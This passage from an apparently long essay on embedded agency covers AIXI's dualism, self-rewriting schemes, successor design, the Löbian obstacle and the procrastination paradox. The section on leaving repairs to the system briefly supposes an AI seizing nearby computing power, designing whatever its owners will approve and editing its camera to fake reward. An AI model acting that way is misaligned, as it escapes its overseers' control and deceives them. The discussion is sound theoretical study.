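A third commenter proposed a way for AIXItl to write programs for its own robot safely. AIXItl would run as a "virtual" agent, with no direct connection to the robot's inputs and outputs. In each cycle, the robot would:

1. give the virtual AIXItl the complete state of the machine as its observation;
2. take AIXItl's output to be a new program;
3. save a backup of the machine, with AIXItl in it, in a register that doesn't run;
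4. load the new program and run it.

Three restrictions would keep this safe. AIXItl would have to write in a language where every program eventually stops. Its programs could not modify the backup, and the system would add an instruction to the end of each one to reload the backup. However bad a program was, the backup would restore AIXItl afterwards, and it could learn from the result.

The commenter concluded that Soares was wrong to say that a machine running AIXItl can't rewrite its code. That seems right, and Omega's demands allow the scheme. The check covers only the first eight registers, so the backup could go in a later one, and the code that runs after the loop in R7 could restore it. The safe language would need to allow Omega's wait loops, which stop only when the world clears R2. AIXItl could at least produce the right register contents, though the commenter did not show that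 it would ever discover them.

The scheme works because AIXItl plans as if it will be there to choose the next action, and the backup makes that otherwise mistaken assumption true. It still doesn't know that the robot it is programming also runs AIXItl. As far as it can tell, it receives a description of some robot, sends back a program and receives another description.

The commenter said this leaves several problems unsolved. AIXItl still doesn't understand that it can die. It doesn't control the backup, and something in the environment could damage the backup or the procedure that restores it. A stricter Omega might also require the backup's register to be empty. The commenter suggested letting AIXItl choose where to store the backup, for example on a hard drive, and automatically checking that every program includes a working restore procedure. This would handle the stricter Omega, but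 AIXItl would still depend on a checking system that it doesn't know it needs.

The commenter did not mention that this arrangement also prevents the robot from permanently improving its planner. Every program ends by restoring the old AIXItl, so each cycle begins with the same program and the same dualist model. If the robot could edit the backup, it could improve itself, but one bad edit could again leave it unable to make another. Whether a dualist's mistake survives when the successor really is a new program is a separate question. Soares granted that someone could probably make a version of AIXItl useful in this way, but thought it simpler to study self-modification with models designed for the purpose.

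### When thinking produces heat

A robot's program can matter even if nobody reads it. In Soares's HeatingUp game, Rob can cooperate with Omega or exploit it, and Omega can cooperate or defect. In each cell of the table, Rob's payoff comes first:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Rob exploits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rob can exploit Omega only after a long computation, which makes its computer hot. Omega can measure the heat, and it defects if and only if Rob heats up, so Rob can't get 3. Rob gets 2 if it cooperates without thinking hard, and 1 if it thinks hard, whatever it then decides.

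AIXItl runs a huge number of programs before every action, so it is always hot and always gets 1. It can't decide to think less during the game, because its definition fixes the amount of computation. The backup scheme could help, because while one of AIXItl's programs is running, AIXItl exists only as stored data and produces no heat of its own. It could do its thinking beforehand, then load a simple program that cooperates until the game is over.

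A commenter suggested that Rob could instead run hot in every round but usually cooperate, so that Omega could learn nothing from Rob's temperature. If Rob exploits Omega in a fraction $p$ of the rounds, Omega gets $2(1-p)$ on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Omega does better by cooperating when $p$ is less than one half. Rob would then average $2+p$, which is more than it gets by staying cool. Soares replied that his Omega follows its rule however much that lowers its payoff, and that other strategies might work against a more flexible opponent. The reply is fair, but it makes the game depend on Omega having committed to a rule that could greatly reduce its payoff.

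### Wyeth's criticism and a better example

Cole Wyeth discusses another version of the game, in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes and may take one. The agent could also crack the box open and take all ten, but this requires a very large amount of computation, and the box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. People usually claim that AIXI can't handle this because it doesn't know that a piece of hardware computes its decisions.

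Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers this a poor example. If a practical approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, it can learn their consequences, including the heat and the loss of the prizes. If it doesn't, the problem is somewhat unfair, though the agent could still learn from similar cases to predict that it will heat up. Which case applies depends on how much of the machine we count as the agent.

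Even with Wyeth's criticism, AIXItl as Hutter defined it still loses, because it has no control over how much it computes. But the criticism does show that this lack of control causes the loss, rather than an inability to learn about heat. AIXItl has the same limitation in the Precommitment game. In both cases, it could predict the outcome correctly and still be unable to change it.

Wyeth therefore changes the example so that the computer, when it overheats, carries out actions the agent did not intend. He also gives a simpler version, credited to Samuel Alexander, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms can flip bits in the robot's memory and make it misbehave. According to Wyeth, AIXI would never learn to stay out of those rooms, because it plans its own decisions instead of predicting them. It would keep going back, each time planning to behave properly.

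Suppose the robot enters a room to close a valve. Its planner selects "turn the valve", but a flipped bit changes this to "drive forward" and the robot hits a wall. If its memory records the action it actually took, the robot will later find that it drove forward and hit a wall, which is what it would expect from driving forward in any room. After ten visits, it may have noticed that visits to this room tend to end badly. But each record also includes a bad move that seems to explain the result, and AIXI's formula assumes that the robot will make the best move next time.

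The problem depends on what the robot remembers. If it kept a record of what its planner selected, it would see that "turn the valve" often leads to a collision in this room. It could then treat the room like one where the motors jam, and avoid going in. Wyeth calls this "action corruption", where the environment makes an agent do something other than what its policy selected. He and Hutter have proposed a version of AIXI that works out at every step what it would have chosen.

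Soares had similarly argued that AIXItl would give up nothing to protect its memory chip from cosmic rays. In his view, it could learn to avoid the rays only where the bits they flip happen to reduce the reward it expects, which will not be true in every situation. In the radioactive room, the damage does lower the reward, but the robot relies on its own records and blames its past choices instead of the room.

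## Does the builder's mistake pass to the successor?

Wyeth's cleaning robot keeps going back into the radioactive room because it expects to make the best move each time. Suppose its owners ask it to design its replacement, and one option is to put a lead box around the memory chip. The box is heavy, so the new robot would work more slowly. If the old robot sees no point in the box, it will leave the box out. If the new robot plans in the same way, it may leave the box out of the next design too.

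### The argument that dualism is inherited

The argument has three premises:

1. A builder chooses between designs by using its own model of the world to predict what each would achieve.
2. A dualist's model leaves out the fact that its own choices depend on physical parts.
3. Anything that is useful only because of this fact, such as a lead box or a habit of checking one's memory for errors, therefore adds nothing to the result that the builder predicts.

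If these premises are true, a dualist will not give up anything to get a successor that understands it is part of the world. Each generation will judge the next the same way, so the mistake will persist.

Training may not help much. Xia, AIXI's defender in *The Problem with AIXI*, suggests rewarding AIXI whenever it makes what looks like an upgrade to its hardware. Bensinger replies that this has the same weakness as punishing it for going near volcanoes, because AIXI would learn only what makes its trainers reward or punish it. On this view, AIXI would install the lead box if its trainers rewarded it for doing so.

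The conclusion is slightly different for AIXI itself, which has no reason to choose or avoid an embedded successor. It can predict that a lead box will slow the robot down, but its formula, as in Botworld, doesn't favor a good replacement program over a bad one. In practice, having no preference for an embedded successor is nearly as bad as avoiding one, because far more programs plan badly than plan well.

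The weak point is the step from the second premise to the third. The second premise is about the builder's *own* choices, but the value of a lead box depends on the successor's choices. A dualist can correctly model the chips, wires and programs of every other machine. The third premise follows only if the builder thinks of the successor as itself.

### What a builder learns from separate machines

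Bensinger writes that if AIXI were an immortal hypercomputer building computable machines to work in the world, it "would soon learn not to build Cartesians", which seems to contradict the whole argument. He adds that dualism isn't a plausible fixed point of self-improvement. A fixed point here is a design that keeps producing the same design when it tries to produce something better.

He gives no proof, but there is a simple argument for the first claim. AIXI's hypothesis class includes worlds that contain such machines, because they are computable. To AIXI, the machines are objects like doors and crates. It can watch a robot with a bare chip drive into a wall and learn that radiation caused the mistake. Once it knows enough about magnets and memory chips, it can also predict a failure it has never seen, such as what a magnet would do to a robot it hasn't built yet. It only has to find that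 robots which neglect their own chips bring in less reward, and it can do that without the concept of dualism.

This is limited evidence about self-improvement, because the AIXI in Bensinger's example is outside the world, where nothing can destroy it while it learns, and it is making other machines rather than replacing itself. Bensinger is pessimistic about self-replacement in the same passage. He writes that a dualist (or its programmers) would have to find the modification that removes the dualism before making much progress on others. He thinks that even the best dualists would not go through an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement makes the next one easier.

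The claim about fixed points could be true even if no dualist ever corrects its own dualism. A lineage stops being dualist if one of its members builds an embedded successor, but also if its last member erases its own planner.

### The same two designs, judged twice

Bensinger gives no numbers, so these are invented. A warehouse robot comes in two designs, and the job lasts 100 steps. The dualist design has a bare chip and moves one crate per step, but after each step there is a 5% chance that overheating destroys its planner for good. The embedded design plans as if its moves depend on its chip, so it carries a cooling unit. The extra weight slows it to 0.9 crates per step, but its planner never fails.

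Imagine first a builder that makes separate robots and counts the crates they move. A dualist robot has a 95% chance of still working at the second step, about 90% at the third, and so on. On average it moves

$$\sum_{k=0}^{99} 0.95^k = \frac{1-0.95^{100}}{0.05} \approx 19.9$$

crates. The embedded robot moves 90, so the builder chooses the embedded design.

Suppose a builder will replace itself with one of these robots and assumes that it will still make the choices afterward. It expects to control either body for all 100 steps, so the only difference it sees between them is that one is faster.

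| | Dualist design | Embedded design |
|---|---|---|
| Crates per step | 1 | 0.9 |
| Chance of destruction after each step | 5% | 0% |
| Forecast when building a separate robot | 19.9 | 90 |
| Forecast when replacing itself | 100 | 90 |

This builder chooses the dualist design, and on average it moves 19.9 crates instead of the 100 it expected. The same machine could watch dozens of bare-chip robots fail, correctly predict that the next one will fail too, and still expect to manage well in the same kind of body itself. So Bensinger can be right about separate machines, and the argument for inheritance can still hold for self-replacement.

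The forecast of 100 is an extreme case. It belongs to a builder that gives no probability at all to being as fragile as the robots it has watched. If it gives this a probability $p$, its forecast for the dualist design becomes

$$100(1-p) + 19.9\,p = 100 - 80.1\,p$$

which drops below 90 once $p$ is more than about one in eight. So the builder doesn't have to be convinced that its mind is physical. With these numbers, a moderate suspicion is enough for it to choose an embedded successor, and the mistake would end with that generation.

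AIXI would start with $p$ far below one in eight. With the 20-bit handover instruction from before, $p$ is about one in a million, and the forecast falls by less than a ten-thousandth of a crate. Watching other robots fail would raise $p$ only if AIXI already favored explanations in which it is the same kind of machine.

The dualist design can also be the better one. If the chance of destruction after each step is 0.1% instead of 5%, a dualist robot moves about 95 crates on average, compared with 90 for the embedded robot. Dualists do better whenever the chance is below about 0.2% a step, so even a builder with a perfectly accurate model would make them while the warehouse stayed cool. If the company then moved to a hotter building, all the robots in service would lack cooling units, and none of them would predict any benefit from adding one.

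A longer job favors the embedded design. Over 1,000 steps, the break-even point falls to about 0.02% a step. The danger also affects how soon a builder could learn which design is better. At 5% a step, about six out of ten trial robots will have failed within 20 steps. At 0.2%, fewer than two in ten will fail over the whole of the original, shorter job, so a small trial would reveal little about which design is better. Near the break-even point, though, choosing the wrong design makes little difference.

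Bensinger's builder might also learn something narrower than he suggests. Suppose there is a third design, a dualist trained to rest whenever its casing feels warm. It doesn't know that it has a planner, but the habit protects it completely from overheating, and it moves 95 crates in 100 steps, more than the embedded design. A builder that expects no danger except heat should choose this dualist. The embedded design is better only if the builder expects so many other dangers, such as magnets, leaks or careless technicians, that training a separate habit for each would be laborious or unreliable. So a builder that judges by results in a world with few dangers may learn to build dualists with habits that protect them from those dangers.

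### The causal decision theorist's successor

A well-known puzzle in decision theory has a similar structure and shows more precisely how a builder can correct part of its outlook in a successor while passing on the rest.

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor called Omega puts two boxes in front of you, and you can take both or only the second. The first is transparent and contains \$1,000. The second is opaque, and Omega has put \$1,000,000 in it only if it predicted that you would leave the first. Under causal decision theory, you compare actions by what they would cause. Your choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, so taking both boxes always gets you \$1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. A causal decision theorist therefore takes both, and nearly always finds the opaque box empty.

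Suppose that a causal decision theorist can write a program at 7:00 that will play in its place. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online reference work, describes the program it would write. The answer depends on when Omega makes its prediction:

| What Omega bases its prediction on | Program takes one box | Program takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The new program, read after 7:00 | \$1,000,000 | \$1,000 |
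| The old agent, examined before 7:00 | Whatever is in the opaque box | The same, plus \$1,000 |

If Omega will read the new program, writing a one-boxer causes Omega to predict one-boxing and fill the box. Causal decision theory recommends this without any change to its principles. The Precommitment game works the same way, since Omega reads Rob's registers after Rob has filled them. If Omega examined the old agent at 6:59, nothing the agent writes at 7:00 can affect the prediction, so the agent writes a program that takes both boxes. Omega will have foreseen this, and the program will get \$1,000.

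The agent thus writes a successor that takes one box in Newcomb problems where the prediction came after 7:00, and both boxes where it came before. It has a motive to include the exception for earlier predictions only if it thinks its successor might face one based on an examination before 7:00. In that case, the agent calculates that the exception is worth \$1,000.

More rewriting doesn't remove the exception. According to Arbital, all later descendants will treat the moment when the first agent wrote its successor's code as special. Suppose the successor writes its own replacement at 8:00. The successor already takes one box if Omega read its code at 7:30, and it writes its replacement to do the same. If Omega's prediction is based on an examination at 6:59, the successor still calculates that one-boxing gains nothing, so it passes on the exception with the original time of 7:00. If the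 first agent had delayed the rewrite until 8:00, the whole lineage would have inherited an exception with that time instead.

Both the causal decision theorist and the self-replacing robot give a successor a trait only if their own model predicts that the trait will lead to a better result. The causal decision theorist's model includes the effect of new code on later predictions, so the theorist corrects its behavior for those predictions. The comparison goes no further, because causal decision theory isn't a form of dualism. A causal decision theorist may know that it is a program on a chip and that Omega can read the chip.

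Causal decision theorists also deny that there is an error to pass on. In their view, one-boxers end up richer because Omega gives better options to people who choose irrationally. Whether the opaque box is full or empty, taking both boxes yields \$1,000 more. It can make sense to turn yourself into a one-boxer before Omega looks, but only because Omega rewards it, and a rich enough predictor could make it sensible to turn yourself into almost anything. On this account, the successor's exception is correct and remains correct in every descendant that copies it.

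Their opponents answer that a theory of how to choose should be judged by how well its followers do, and that a lineage without the exception would collect the million in both rows of the table. The two sides disagree about what counts as choosing well, so the causal decision theorist can correctly predict that its successor will get \$1,000 and still defend the program that earns it. In the warehouse case, by contrast, the robot expected to move 100 crates and moved about 20, so its forecast was false by any standard.

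Other critics have looked for cases where causal decision theory fails by its own standards. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses one by Oesterheld and Conitzer, called Adversarial Offer With Opt-Out. You can first pay \$0.20 to opt out of the game. If you don't, you may buy one of two boxes for \$1, or neither. A reliable predictor has put \$3 in each box she predicted you wouldn't buy.

You can buy only one box, so there must be at least one that you think you are no more than 50% likely to buy. You should give that box about an even chance or better of containing \$3, which makes it worth at least \$1.50. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, you should therefore buy it under orthodox causal decision theory. But if the predictor is right nine times out of ten, the box you buy will contain \$3 only one time in ten, and you will lose \$0.70 on average. If you can foresee this in the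 first stage, you will pay the \$0.20, a certain loss. Someone who follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for, pays nothing and buys nothing. Schwarz notes that the argument relies on an assumption about how the orthodox theory evaluates the options, so a causal decision theorist who rejects the assumption can escape the loss.

If the assumption is right, the agent in the first stage does something that AIXI's formula rules out. It treats its own later choice as an event to predict, expects that choice to be bad, and pays to avoid it. If it could instead write a successor before the predictor made her prediction, it could keep the \$0.20 by writing one that never buys a box. So an agent that can foresee its own behavior can remove from its successor a fault that it still has itself.

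### Can designers leave the repair to the system?

If a dualist AI can judge separate machines accurately, perhaps its designers could tolerate its dualism for a while and ask it to design a better version of itself. A reader called Adele_L suggested this in a comment on *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014). The designers would then switch the AI off, check the design, build it and repeat the process with the new AI. At some point they would ask the current AI to solve the problem of dualism, and base the next generation on its answer.

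Adele_L thought dualism might even be useful in the meantime. A dualist AI would be easier to switch off. It might also have a built-in safeguard, because an ambitious one that noticed a lot of computing power within easy reach might reprogram it for its own purposes and destroy itself, not realizing that it was running on that computer. Adele_L didn't claim to know how plausible this was.

Bensinger agreed with the general strategy. He wrote that nobody will build a perfect system in one go, so designers will have to accept some flaws, and they should choose ones that the system can fix later and that don't make it unsafe until then. But he doubted that dualism was that kind of flaw. A dualist AI meant to improve itself would probably just break, unless a mostly automatic evolutionary process happened to produce successful successors. Human programmers could keep improving it by hand, but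 the AI's own intelligence would not be much help, because it has no defined hypotheses about self-modification. He expected progress to slow as the work approached the limits of human understanding.

This is a good objection to an AI that edits itself, but a weaker one to Adele_L's proposal. Her AI designs a machine that people will build after they switch the AI off, and a dualist can have good hypotheses about such a machine. The AI's motive is more of a problem. If it works for reward, as AIXI does, it will design whatever it expects its owners to approve, so the result depends on how well they can check the design.

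Bensinger also worried about the AI's goals during the transition. He thought a dualist would not care about any temporary values its designers gave it, except as patterns in its own experience. Adele_L questioned this, since an AI with a decent model of the world could surely try to make as many paperclips as possible according to that model. Bensinger accepted the point and mentioned a variant of AIXI, designed by Alex Mennen, that has preferences about its environment. But he thought such an agent might still go wrong in strange ways, such as editing its camera to see paperclips everywhere and mistaking this for a godlike power to change reality.

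His last objection seems to me the strongest. He did not understand the pattern in dualists' mistakes well enough to stay ahead of them, and in the time it would take to work the pattern out, people could plausibly have built an agent without the flaw. Adele_L's owners need this understanding to check a design, because they have to recognize one that handles its own embeddedness properly. If they could do that reliably, they would already have solved much of the problem. In the discussion of *The Problem with AIXI*, a commenter called hairyfigment similarly argued that people can't leave this work to an AI built on AIXI's model. They also can't copy the answer from themselves, because to the extent that their own brains solve the problem, they don't know how.

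Yudkowsky, replying in the same thread as Adele_L, was less worried about dualism than about untidy self-modification. He compared AIXI with Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could change its own rules. He wrote that a system like Eurisko would modify itself in a completely ad hoc way and have no stable properties that anyone could specify. Avoiding this requires a cleaner design, and he thought Hutter and Schmidhuber were relatively close to one, although AIXI itself would not work as a foundation. But he did not think fixing the dualism could be left until later, because stable self-modification depends on the system's model of how it works and on how it tries to change itself, and a dualist system would have to repair itself using a faulty self-model.

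Another commenter, V_V, thought Bensinger was mixing up two problems. One is how to learn from rewards in a world where some mistakes are permanent. V_V didn't expect a general solution to this and thought an agent would need either supervision or prior knowledge of its particular environment. The other is how to plan when an action may change the planner, which V_V considered easier. AIXI can't do this because its hypothesis class doesn't include itself, but a computable variant might easily represent itself as part of its environment. V_V tentatively suggested Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement.

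The warehouse numbers partly support V_V. Once a builder assigns enough probability to being as fragile as the robots it watches, choosing the right successor takes only simple arithmetic. Getting the builder to assign that probability before it makes a fatal edit is harder. But computability isn't enough, since AIXItl is computable and still a dualist.

V_V also pointed out that people seem to begin as dualists and change their minds when they see enough evidence. Even those who believe in souls generally act on the knowledge that drugs and head injuries affect thinking. This is good evidence that a mind can start with dualist intuitions and get past them. Whether it applies to AIXI depends on whether AIXI's dualism is a belief or part of its structure. A commenter called cromulented argued that AIXI is structurally unable to believe anything else, which may not be true of humans. If so,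 more evidence would not change AIXI's rule for choosing actions.

Xia proposes a repair that doesn't require a new machine. AIXI considers every computable way of predicting its inputs, so at least one of its programs reasons as an embedded agent would. If embedded reasoners predict better, AIXI will eventually give most weight to such a program and use its predictions. A large enough AIXItl would contain a copy of Bensinger thinking about AIXItl, and Xia asks why some pattern of rewards couldn't get it to use what that copy knows.

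Bensinger answers that AIXI can't recognize this program as an expert on self-modification, because programs gain weight only by predicting AIXI's inputs. He argues that, as with predictions of death, a simpler program could match the expert's predictions so far and then make dualist predictions about a drastic change. AIXI would need data that only the expert could predict by simple means, and it isn't clear what that data would be. His argument assumes that the dualist program is simpler, which is the point at issue in the unresolved dispute about program length.

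The opposite policy is to build the repaired version from the start, on the grounds that a good agent would turn itself into that version at the first opportunity. Wyeth considers an argument of this form in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, where the proposed end point is an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT). Such an agent keeps every commitment it would have wanted to make before it learned anything. It therefore has no reason to rewrite itself, which means that its design tiles.

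In Wyeth's example, Omega offers you \$10 if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays you \$1,000, but only if you would have refused the \$10. Before the toss, refusing is the better policy, worth \$500 on average against \$5, so an agent that expects such offers would want to commit to refusing. But Wyeth sees no strong reason for it to commit retroactively. If it already knows that the coin landed tails when it hears of the offer, its best option seems to be to take the \$10. The causal decision theorist's successor similarly treats what came before the rewrite differently from what comes after. Wyeth considers this kind of distinction sensible, because an agent that is updateless from the beginning will make sacrifices for worlds that its designers already know are not real. He wants agents to learn about the actual world before they commit to anything irreversible.

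This doesn't give designers a reason to start with a dualist. An agent that keeps updating benefits from waiting because it learns which world it is in. A dualist learns the same facts about the world as an embedded agent but is more likely to destroy itself in the meantime.

However, Wyeth's advice about the waiting period applies to dualists. He warns that an agent with write access to its own code will usually just give itself brain damage, unless something clearly marks the code as off limits until the agent knows what it is doing. He describes two ways to prevent this. Designers can withhold the ability to self-modify until the agent is roughly as intelligent as they are, or they can build an agent that doesn't want to modify itself at first, for example because its prior makes it cautious or because it trusts only its designers to change its code.

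Withholding the ability to edit its own code is safer for a dualist agent, because it is hard to make an agent cautious about editing code that it doesn't connect with its own choices. Withholding this ability also makes AIXI's assumption about its future choices true more often. But Wyeth notes that an embedded agent can never fully trust that it controls what its future selves do, and gives action corruption as another example. Removing the robot's permission to edit its planner doesn't protect it from the radiation in the next room.

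## How an agent can trust a successor that reasons as well as it does

AIXI's formula assumes that tomorrow's choices will be good. An embedded robot knows that a program on a chip will choose tomorrow's moves, so it needs a reason to expect that program to choose well. Such a reason is hard to find, even when the program is an exact copy of the one the robot runs today.

A successor worth building will often find moves that the robot building it would not have thought of, so the robot cannot check every move in advance. It has to trust it on general grounds, such as how the successor makes its choices. This problem is called Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as the problem of how to reason about and trust agents that are much smarter than you.

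### A robot that acts only on proof

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem using an agent that takes an action only if it can prove that the action serves its goal. Any action with such a proof is acceptable, even if another would be better. Suppose a warehouse robot works this way, and its goal is that no crate ever falls. It writes its proofs in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough to reason about programs.

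The robot wants to build a successor that also acts only on proofs in T. Building is an action, so the robot first needs a proof that no crate will fall once the successor takes over. Write $G$ for the goal, $D_b$ for "the successor does $b$", and $\Box$ for "T proves that". The proof should go like this:

1. $D_b \to \Box(D_b \to G)$. The robot can read this off the successor's program, which does $b$ only after finding a proof that $b$ serves the goal.
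2. $\Box(D_b \to G) \to (D_b \to G)$. If T proves that $b$ serves the goal, then it does.
3. $D_b \to G$. This follows from lines 1 and 2.

If the successor always does something that has passed its test, then line 3, proved for every possible $b$, gives $G$.

T can prove line 2 only if it can already prove line 3 without line 2, even though line 2 seems harmless because the robot already relies on T for everything it does. This is a case of Löb's theorem: for every statement $P$, if T proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", then T proves $P$.

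The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true". If we add to T the assumption that $P$ is false, the enlarged system can prove that T does not prove $P$. If T does not prove $P$, adding "$P$ is false" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged system can therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it must be inconsistent. Since "$P$ is false" contradicts T, T proves $P$.

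The robot can therefore approve its successor only if it directly proves that each action the successor might take is safe. This limit, called the Löbian obstacle, defeats the purpose of a successor that finds its own moves. Adding line 2 to T as an axiom for every statement doesn't help, because T would then prove everything, including that ramming the shelves keeps the crates safe.

### Ten generations and no more

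One way around the obstacle is to give the successor a slightly weaker system. Fallenstein and Soares describe a sequence of such systems in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. The first, $T_0$, is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The next, $T_1$, adds an axiom for every statement that if $T_0$ proves the statement, it is true. $T_2$ adds the same axioms about $T_1$, and so on. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because each new set of axioms is about the previous system.

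A robot that uses $T_{10}$ can prove line 2 for a successor that uses $T_9$. That successor can approve one that uses $T_8$, and so on until the tenth successor, which uses $T_0$. $T_0$ has no axioms about the reliability of any system, so the tenth successor can't approve an eleventh by this argument.

The tenth successor may be just as good at moving crates, since almost all ordinary mathematics can be done in ZFC. It can still build machines simple enough to check move by move, but it can't approve a successor that reasons as well as it does, even an exact copy.

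Starting higher up only postpones this. A robot that starts with $T_{1000}$ and updates itself every night will reach the bottom in less than three years. It may have far less time, because Fallenstein and Soares treat an agent that leaves its program alone as one that rewrites itself into an identical agent. If every decision counts as a generation, a robot that makes ten decisions a second will reach the bottom in under two minutes. An embedded agent therefore has to justify even continuing unchanged, which a dualist agent takes for granted.

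### The same obstacle with a fallback plan

Fallenstein and Soares find the obstacle again in a setting adapted from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's model of agents embedded in space and time. In that model, the environment determines which policy runs next. An action therefore includes both what the robot's arm does and what program the robot has afterwards.

Their agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever component called the suggester, which it doesn't fully trust. The suggester proposes an action and supplies a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof, and takes the fallback action if the proof is invalid. Leaving out today's observation, the expected utility of an action $a$ that puts a new policy $\pi'$ in charge is

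$$EU(a) = P(*)\,U_* + \sum_{o} P(o)\, EU'(o, \pi'(o))$$

Here $o$ is what the agent might observe next, $P(o)$ is the probability of observing it, and $EU'$ is the expected utility of the new policy's response. The star stands for a breakdown of the boundary between agent and environment, such as when radiation flips a bit in the planner, so that the agent no longer just observes something and carries out its chosen action. Unlike AIXI, this agent can take such accidents into account, although the formula reduces them all to a single probability and a single utility.

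To approve the new policy, the agent has to show that the new fallback is at least as good as the old one, which depends on facts about the warehouse. It also has to show that the new suggester will never make things worse than the new fallback. Its designers believe this because the agent departs from the fallback only when T proves that departing is no worse, and what T proves is true. The agent can't use the same argument, because the claim that what T proves is true is line 2 again.

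The Gödel machine, which V_V suggested as a cure for dualism, has this problem too. According to Fallenstein and Soares, it also has another, because it can't prove that its own proof system is consistent. A machine with an inconsistent system might accept any policy, including, by luck, the best one. Since the Gödel machine can't rule out that its own system is inconsistent, it can't prove that a rewrite would be strictly better than staying the same, which it must do before rewriting itself.

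### The button that nobody presses

Suppose we ignore Löb's theorem and let the robot assume that whatever its successor proves is true, even though both use the same proof system. Fallenstein and Soares give a simple example in which this assumption justifies a terrible decision.

In the procrastination paradox, a robot's goal is to get a button pressed, and it doesn't matter when. The robot can press the button now or do nothing, in which case it will be in the same position at the next step, with the same program. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so it concludes that it is fine to wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

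The robot can't complete this argument in plain ZFC. It finds no proof that waiting is safe, so it presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is what prevents the paradox in ZFC, and that anyone who removes the obstacle must take care not to bring the paradox back.

The ladder limits the damage, because a robot that starts with $T_{10}$ can put the task off at most ten times. The robot at the bottom can't pass the task on, so it presses the button. The limit on generations therefore also lets each robot rely on its successors to get the task done.

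### Partial repairs

Fallenstein later found an endless sequence of systems that avoids the limit. Each system proves only true statements, and can prove that the next is right about statements that a computer-checkable condition holds at every step. "No crate has fallen by step $t$, for any $t$" has this form, but "someone will press the button at some step" does not. A robot could therefore go on approving successors forever on the grounds that they won't drop a crate, but it could not approve putting off the button press forever.

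Fallenstein and Soares extend this to agents that compare expected utilities, provided that later steps count for less and less. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, everything after the tenth step together counts for less than a thousandth of the total. If one plan is worse than another, the difference must then show up after a finite number of steps. The claim that a plan is at least as good as the fallback can therefore be restated as a claim about what happens by every step, which is the form the method requires. This extension requires the agent to discount the future and to have computable utilities and discount factors. The agent also can't extend the same trust to goals that have no deadline. Fallenstein and Soares consider this approach more promising than the ladder, but still regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

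Another repair changes what the agent has to establish. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, adds a predicate for what a reasoner may assert, separate from what it can prove. It stresses that delegating requires much more of an agent than acting does, because the first agent has to affirm in advance every judgment the second might make. For a machine that edits itself, the paper suggests, the repair could amount to restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. The machine and its successors would then permanently keep some of the original design, including any mistakes in it.

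ZFC comes close to proving its own consistency without any repair. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) points out that, for each finite list of its axioms, ZFC can prove that the list is consistent. ZFC can also prove that such a proof exists for every finite list. Since a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, ZFC could prove its own consistency if it could go from "ZFC can prove that each list is consistent" to "each list is consistent", which is the step that line 2 needs.

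### Trusting on evidence

People usually trust a successor on the basis of evidence, not proof. A shopkeeper hands the shop over to her daughter after watching her run it for a year, and an engineer might put a dozen trial robots to work and see how they do. If evidence is enough for them, the Löbian obstacle may seem to be a problem only for an odd kind of agent that nobody would build.

This objection is right about Löb's theorem. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so a robot that is 99% sure its successor will be careful isn't claiming anything the theorem rules out. But as Demski and colleagues point out, Armstrong did not go on to show that probabilistic agents trust their successors.

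Proof also gives an embedded agent less certainty than it seems to. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because they depend on arbitrary assumptions about probabilities, including the probability that its own memory is reliable. Even a perfect proof about a program won't help much if the chip stops running the program as written.

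Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they defend it as a natural tool for reasoning about source code. They expect self-improving systems to use it when they need very high confidence in some property of their next version. The more edits an agent plans to make, the more confidence it needs in each one. If each edit independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake, a lineage has a 99.9% chance of surviving a thousand edits, but only about a 37% chance of surviving a million. Testing could rarely show that an edit's risk is that small.

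The more serious difficulty is that the procrastination paradox doesn't depend on proof. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that uses probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, and Fallenstein showed that the paradox affects it in almost the same form. If the robot at the button is confident enough in its successor's reasoning, it will still leave the button for its successor to press. Evidence about what the successor does can prevent this, since a week of observation would show that nobody had pressed the button. But the robot has no such evidence if it knows only that its successor reasons as it does.

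*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) formally models agents that have strong evidence for their beliefs, never believe contradictory things, and don't always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem can't be derived in the resulting logic, which removes a barrier to trusting a successor. The agent would still need a reason to trust it.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* asks whether a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical procedure that evaluates informal arguments the way a proof checker checks proofs, could trust itself. Suppose someone shows it an argument that there exists a good argument that some number is large. If it trusts itself, it should raise its estimate of the number without seeing the second argument. The paper leaves open whether a rule that allows this would work, because nobody yet understands such an estimator clearly enough.

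The objection shows that Löb's theorem needn't stop embedded agents from building successors, but it leaves open when an agent is justified in trusting its successor, particularly one that will face situations no trial has covered.

### What logical induction adds

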